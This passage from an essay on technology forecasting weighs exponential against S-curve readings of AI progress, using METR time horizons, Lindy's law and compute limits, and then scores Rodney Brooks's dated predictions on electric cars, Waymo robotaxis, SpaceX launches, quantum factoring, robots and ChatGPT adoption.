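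Part of the failure comes from how Ge and colleagues measured errors. METR fits its straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 10 per cent miss counts the same for any model. Ge and colleagues instead minimised squared errors in the horizons themselves. Missing the first estimate of GPT-5's horizon, 2 hours 17 minutes, by 10 per cent is an error of 14 minutes, while missing GPT-4's 4 minutes by half is an error of 2 minutes. Once squared, the GPT-5 error counts almost fifty times as much. The date of the inflection point therefore depended on a handful of models from 2025. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it unfair to compare their fit with METR's.

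They also proposed a model based more on theory, which multiplies two S-curves. One represents an AI model's basic abilities, and the other represents reasoning, which developers add by training the AI model to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released the first such AI model in September 2024. The forecast puts the inflection point for basic abilities two months after that release and the one for reasoning in June 2026. It stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. But in November Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid doubling, and the longest horizon was above even the old seven-month trend. METR had changed its tasks by then, which makes the comparison less exact, but the results don't look like a plateau.

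The idea of multiplied S-curves may hold up even if the forecast does not. If one technology takes off as another levels off, their combined effect can look like a steady exponential until the breakthroughs stop. Brooks's isolated events could then produce the regular record that seems to contradict him. Kurzweil similarly explains the growth of computing by a succession of technologies. But the evidence for this in AI is weak. In the simplified version that Ge and colleagues analyse mathematically, growth slows at each inflection point because one fewer component is still growing, whereas METR's time horizons have been doubling faster.

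Ge and colleagues presented their curve as a plausible alternative and accepted that exponential growth might continue. Their version for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still places the inflection point in the past.

### Betting on more of the same

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, had argued for the opposite default in a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compared talk of an AI slowdown to early 2020, when politicians and journalists treated a pandemic as a remote possibility long after the trend in cases had made its scale obvious. PPC Land reported that he expected models to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. If an eight-hour time horizon counts as meeting that forecast, Opus 4.6 met it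 months early.

An epidemic stops growing when it runs out of people to infect, and epidemiologists can estimate that limit in advance. With a few thousand cases in a world of billions, the limit hardly affects growth over the next month, so extrapolation works. It stops working when infections approach the limit, and the early case numbers don't show when that will happen.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that every exponential eventually flattens but points out that forecasters often announce the flattening too early. The United Nations repeatedly expected the fall in birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly expected the same of the growth in solar power, but both trends continued. Alexander ranks the Pennsylvania researchers' curve first in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame".

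A hall of fame shows that a mistake happens, but not how often. Farmer and Lafond's data are better evidence of that, and over long periods they show a slight tendency towards the opposite mistake of expecting too much. Some AI forecasters have made that mistake too. Naam finds that the tasks AI can complete with 80 per cent success are more than 110 times as long in *AI 2027*, a scenario of accelerating progress towards superintelligence, as those OpenAI and Google see in their own work. The difference is partly because AI does better on benchmarks than in ordinary work.

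For a trend whose causes nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which a process should last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that an observer has no grounds for assuming that they have arrived at a special moment, such as the last 1 per cent of the trend's life. If the trend is T years old, the chance that it ends within the next x years is

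x / (T + x)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then 2/9, or 22 per cent.

Brooks could have used this rule in 2004. His iPod trend was one year old, so the rule would have given it a 1 in 21 chance of lasting another twenty years. The genome trend was 14 years old, and its chance of lasting until 2020 would have been nearly even.

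The weakness of the rule is that someone has to decide when the trend began. If the trend is the faster pace of AI progress since 2024, it is no more than three years old, and the chance of its ending within two years rises to at least 40 per cent. The rule also doesn't support long extrapolations, since even a seven-year-old trend has only a 41 per cent chance of lasting another ten years.

Alexander concludes that anyone who expects AI to stop short of some alarming level must either offer a model of its progress or explain why they reject Lindy's law. This demand is reasonable, but it applies equally to anyone whose forecast depends on the trend continuing for a decade.

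### Naming the limit

A sceptic can meet Alexander's demand by saying what will run out and roughly when. Brooks did this for Moore's law by counting atoms, and his estimate was only a few years too early. He gave no comparable limit for AI in 2017.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. While that share is small, developers can expand reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute by taking compute away from other training. Once the share reaches half, they can at most double the compute for reinforcement learning that way, and after that it can grow only as fast as the total. METR's November figure was still about tenfold a year, so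 there is no sign of a slowdown yet. If growth hasn't slowed by the end of 2027, it will be clear that the forecast was wrong and which assumption was mistaken.

Money is a limit that anyone can estimate. If higher spending supplied all the growth in training compute that better chips don't, spending would rise about 3.4-fold a year. The cost of a training run would then go from $1 billion to $100 billion in under four years and to $1 trillion in under six. Investors will refuse to pay at some point, but whether they stop at $100 billion or $1 trillion changes the date by only about two years.

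Even if budgets stayed flat, compute would keep growing exponentially as long as chips improved at their recent rate. Its doubling time would lengthen from about five months to 1.7 years, so AI progress would probably slow down rather than plateau.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 how large a training run physical limits would allow by 2030. Electricity was the tightest constraint, allowing about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, followed by chip production at 50,000 times and data at 80,000 times. These are central estimates with wide ranges. Even so, if training compute grows fivefold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it passes the electricity limit around the end of 2028 and the data limit in early 2030.

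Data may be less of a constraint than it looks because, as Alexander notes, researchers keep finding new ways to generate it. The forecasters he follows model data centres and other inputs in detail, and in May 2026 they thought scaling could continue at its current rate for another few years. They disagree about whether AI's contribution to research could speed up scaling after that.

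## Brooks's own predictions and how he scores them

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published *My Dated Predictions* (2018), which gives dates for developments in self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. This was riskier than saying that a trend will stop some day. He promised to review the predictions every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He begins the post by remarking that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after its first working demonstration. He had listed this as the seventh error in his 2017 essay, separate from exponentialism, so most of the predictions concern how quickly people will use technologies rather than how quickly the technologies will improve.

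### How the scoring works

Brooks labels each date in one of three ways. NET 2027 means the event will happen no earlier than 2027, BY 2027 means it will happen by then, and NIML ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050. Some events have both a NET and a BY, which form a window. He never edits the predictions. When a date comes due, he colours it green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic.

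In January 2025 Brooks (2025) added a category called "hemming and hawing". It covers things that look like an event he expected much later but fall short of what their makers promised, usually because people are helping out of sight.

In January 2026, a quarter of the way from 2018 to 2050, Brooks concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well" but were slightly too optimistic overall. He found this ironic, since many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. That July, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he retired the long tables and settled seven more dates early. That left 19 open, five of them marked NIML ("not in my lifetime"). He will continue the yearly reviews, which will also cover five newer predictions about the decade to 2036.

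| Event settled early | Brooks's date | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | BY 2026 | Both companies had paused flights |
| Regular paid flights to orbit | NET 2027 | Two in 2025; the next due in 2027 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | NET 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A major city closes a sizeable area to human drivers | NET 2027 | No city had plans, except perhaps Singapore |
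| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Five cities in 2025, ten planned for 2026 |
| A robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks | NET 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
| Robots in use that carry parcels from a van into a house | NET 2028 | No plausible demonstration |

All six NET ("no earlier than") predictions held, and the only BY prediction failed. A NET prediction fails only if the event happens before the given date, so an event that happens twenty years after it, or never, still counts as a success. Brooks's tables contain 36 NET dates and only 10 BY dates. Under this scoring, a forecaster who wrote "NET 2100" beside every event would score almost perfectly, even though the forecasts would be useless.

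In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) acknowledges that a "no earlier than" (NET) prediction can hold even though the event still hasn't happened years later, and he marks such predictions in light blue. He had used that colour once, for a freeway lane reserved for driverless cars (NET 2021). He now calls his two predictions about people on Mars, NET 2032 and NET 2036, "wildly optimistic", and he expects to mark both as "having been not wrong".

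A "no earlier than" (NET) date is informative when other people expect the event sooner, as they did with self-driving cars. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 forecasts about them that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none had come true.

### Electric cars and robotaxis

In the third quarter of 2022 Americans bought 205,682 electric cars, 68 per cent more than a year earlier and 6 per cent of all new cars. Brooks calculated that three more years of growth at that rate would take the share to 28 per cent. Even growth of 50 per cent a year would take it to 30 per cent in 2026, a year before his "no earlier than" (NET) date. He warned that one quarter of rapid growth doesn't make a trend. Growth slowed almost immediately. Two years later the share was 8.9 per cent, and he put the doubling time at four to five years. At that pace, the share would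 reach 30 per cent between late 2031 and mid-2033.

Electric cars' share of US sales stayed under 8.5 per cent in 2025, although buyers rushed to claim a federal tax credit before it ended that September. Brooks blames the difficulty of charging a car without a parking space at home, and the cost of tyres, which wear out sooner on heavy electric cars. He now says that he was "an extreme optimist", although people once called his prediction far too pessimistic.

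Brooks's date for the 50-city prediction may turn out to be close to the actual one, although a NET only requires that the event not happen sooner. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, served five US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. To prove Brooks wrong, it would then have to expand fivefold in 2027. If it kept doubling every year instead, it would pass 50 in 2029, close to his date.

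### The argument over Waymo

Brooks also predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked, even in a limited part of one major US city, before 2032. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He did not count the prediction as a plain miss, because people help the cars remotely, and he now gives Waymo as his first example of hemming and hawing.

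In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, a reader called bhelkey accused Brooks of "heavy handed rules lawyering", pointing out that Waymo's cars had driven about 10,000 miles per reported disengagement in California in 2024. Another reader, who claimed to have worked on such systems, replied that a disengagement means returning the car fully to manual control, that remote advice doesn't count as one, and that the companies keep the frequency of remote advice secret. bhelkey then agreed that a car needing help every 10 to 20 minutes would not qualify as driving itself.

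Brooks answers that Waymo has three groups of hidden helpers. Customer agents deal with passengers, remote staff tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right, and gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as shutting a door. He believes the remote staff step in every few miles. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much the cars can depend on them. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

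The remote helpers matter for the business, since much of the point was to save the cost of a driver, but they are a weaker defence of the prediction. In January 2019, before the San Francisco service existed, Brooks wrote that "driverless" ruled out a human "operating it remotely", but Waymo's remote staff advise the car and don't steer it. In July 2026 he also agreed to count services with remote helpers towards the 50-city prediction, which was safe whether or not they counted. By that standard the 2032 prediction has failed, unless one gives a lot of weight to his complaint that the cars sometimes drop him half a block from home.

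bhelkey also objected to Brooks's ruling that no laboratory had shown a robot able to get around a cluttered home. He had excluded small four-legged robots partly because they are unsafe near children, a condition missing from the original prediction. Another reader thought the exclusion fair, since those robots charge through clutter instead of steering around it. An outside judge, or a prediction market with written rules, would have had to settle such questions in advance.

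### Rockets, quantum computers and robots

SpaceX launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times in the first eight years and had reached 582 launches eight years later. Brooks admits that he didn't foresee this, but the miss doesn't count against him in the tables because he had made no prediction about Falcon 9. He also almost included a prediction of when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew too little about the market. That was sensible, but it is another reason to be careful with his score, since he chose the questions himself.

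Brooks describes the Falcon 9 record as sustained growth of 38 per cent a year. That figure is the growth in the cumulative number of launches, and two endpoints are not enough to establish that the growth was exponential. A company launching a steady 67 rockets a year would also have gone from 46 to 582 in eight years. The launch rate did rise, to more than three a week, but three a week is 156 a year, which would add 27 per cent to a total of 582. Increasing the total by 38 per cent would take about 220 launches in 2026.

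SpaceX was its own customer for about half of the launches, many of them for its Starlink internet satellites. It avoided one of Brooks's limits, the point at which buyers want no more, by creating much of the demand itself. Human spaceflight shows no such growth, with 28 people going into orbit in 2024 and 28 in 2025.

Brooks extrapolated an exponential himself when forecasting quantum computing, and got it badly wrong. In 1994 Peter Shor published a method by which a quantum computer could quickly find the prime factors of large numbers, which would break much of the encryption used online. Brooks counts 31 doublings in the size of the largest number factored by a quantum computer between 2001 and late 2024. From this he reckons that breaking 1,024-bit keys, the smallest in commercial use, could be another 500 years away, but his own rate gives about 730 years.

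Brooks's bigger mistake was to treat the number 35 as a 35-bit number. The report he relied on, *The State of Factoring on Quantum Computers* by Willsch, Hanussek and colleagues (2024), gives 35, which has only six bits, as the largest number factored this way. Going from 15 to 35 takes 1.2 doublings, so the exponential growth he describes never happened. At the true rate, reaching 1,024 bits would take about 19,000 years.

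That isn't a useful forecast either. In *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, Gidney (2025) counts the operations that link two quantum bits, which account for most of the computation. Factoring 15 took 21 of them, while a circuit for factoring 21 needs 2,405. Fifteen is unusually easy because most of the multiplications are by one. Gidney doubts that anyone has properly factored even 21, because the experiments used shortcuts equivalent to knowing the answer. He recommends following progress in error correction instead. The largest number factored could stay small for years, then jump if engineers get error correction working at scale, and no curve fitted to past records would predict when.

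Brooks has also accused others of exponentialism about humanoid robots. In January 2025 he objected to forecasts that the robots' prices would fall the way chip prices had. He argued that motors already work fairly close to the limits set by mass, force and energy, so engineers might halve a motor's size once for the same load, but not twice. Apart from their computers, cars have not become exponentially cheaper over a century of mass production.

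This is a good argument against a fall as fast as Moore's law, but a slower exponential remains possible. Many of the products in Farmer and Lafond's data have nothing like a shrinking transistor, yet their costs fell by a fairly steady percentage each year. Brooks's own rule for robots also implies a slow exponential. He says a robot needs at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9 per cent of the time, and ten more for each further nine. At that pace, the failure rate falls tenfold every decade, or halves about every three years.

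### What the AI predictions test

The tables contain little about how quickly AI improves. Of the 14 entries on AI and robotics, six concern what researchers, journalists or investors would come to think, and six concern robots. The other two are an AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse (NET 2030) and a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context without falling into repeated patterns. None of the 14 is about writing software, proving theorems or doing research.

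Brooks expected the conversational agent to be in use by 2025. In January 2026 he marked himself too optimistic because LLMs still lacked a proper memory of past events. His strict reading of definitions worked against him here, and the score was harsh, since ChatGPT had been drawing on users' earlier conversations for months.

He scored himself more generously on the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning. He had predicted that it would arrive no earlier than 2023 and by 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers on it. He counts LLMs as fulfilling this prediction, since they became the big thing in 2023 and rest on a paper from June 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*. The remark about existing papers was a good one, and he admits that he was lucky with the year. But LLMs are deep learning, and Brooks himself describes them as built on the same sort of networks with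 many more layers. As worded, the prediction remains open until the end of 2027.

One of Brooks's predictions bears on his view of AI progress as a series of isolated events. In January 2023, he thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. Instead, developers got much of the improvement by making neural networks larger and training them on more data, as the people he was arguing against had expected.

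His most direct statements about AI's abilities have no dates, so they aren't in the tables. Brooks (2017) used his comparison with a first-month programming student to argue that AI was "a long way" from writing AI systems better than people do, but didn't say how many years that meant. Less than a decade later, METR's time horizons show that models often complete software tasks far beyond any such student. His January 2025 statement that AI was not "on the verge" of eliminating coding as a job or replacing scientists is just as hard to score.

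### Four time scales

In August 2026 Brooks gave a fuller account of why forecasts go wrong. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, by Brooks, separates four processes that people confuse:

- research, which takes ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer, to turn an idea into a solid laboratory demonstration;
- hype, which can spread within months;
- deployment at scale, which typically takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware;
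- change to the whole economy, which takes more than 50 years of deployment at scale.

On this account, AI could improve very quickly while the economy changes slowly. Brooks also says that once a technology works in the laboratory, a "gold rush" often follows, with major refinements of the same idea every six months or so. This describes AI since 2022 better than the "isolated event" of his 2017 essay does, and it is much more compatible with steady progress.

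A reader asked in the comments whether the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps down to ten years with generative AI. Brooks replied that there was "no reason to assume" they were, and that this was the "this time is different" mistake. He compared the reader to people who want to be alive when Jesus returns.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025) reports 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gave a figure of 1.2 billion in September 2026, about one person in seven worldwide. ChatGPT reached that many users in less than four years, so 20 years is plainly wrong as a general rule for software.

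Brooks's claim is more believable for software that forces organisations to change how they work. His example is Linux, a free operating system begun in 1991 that Microsoft adopted only in 2012. In an earlier scorecard he used IPv6, a new internet addressing system that engineers meant to take over by about 2003. The old system still carried more than half of all traffic in 2024. In both cases organisations had to replace something that already worked, whereas anyone with a web browser could try ChatGPT in a minute. Brooks's reply to his reader extends a past pattern to a new case without checking that the same causes apply, which is close to what he accuses exponentialists of doing.

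ChatGPT's growth is nonetheless slowing, as Brooks would expect, because the number of possible users is limited. The number of users doubled three times in the roughly two years to October 2025, then rose by about half in the following year. At that rate, doubling takes about 20 months. Before it doubled three more times, the number of users would exceed the world's population.
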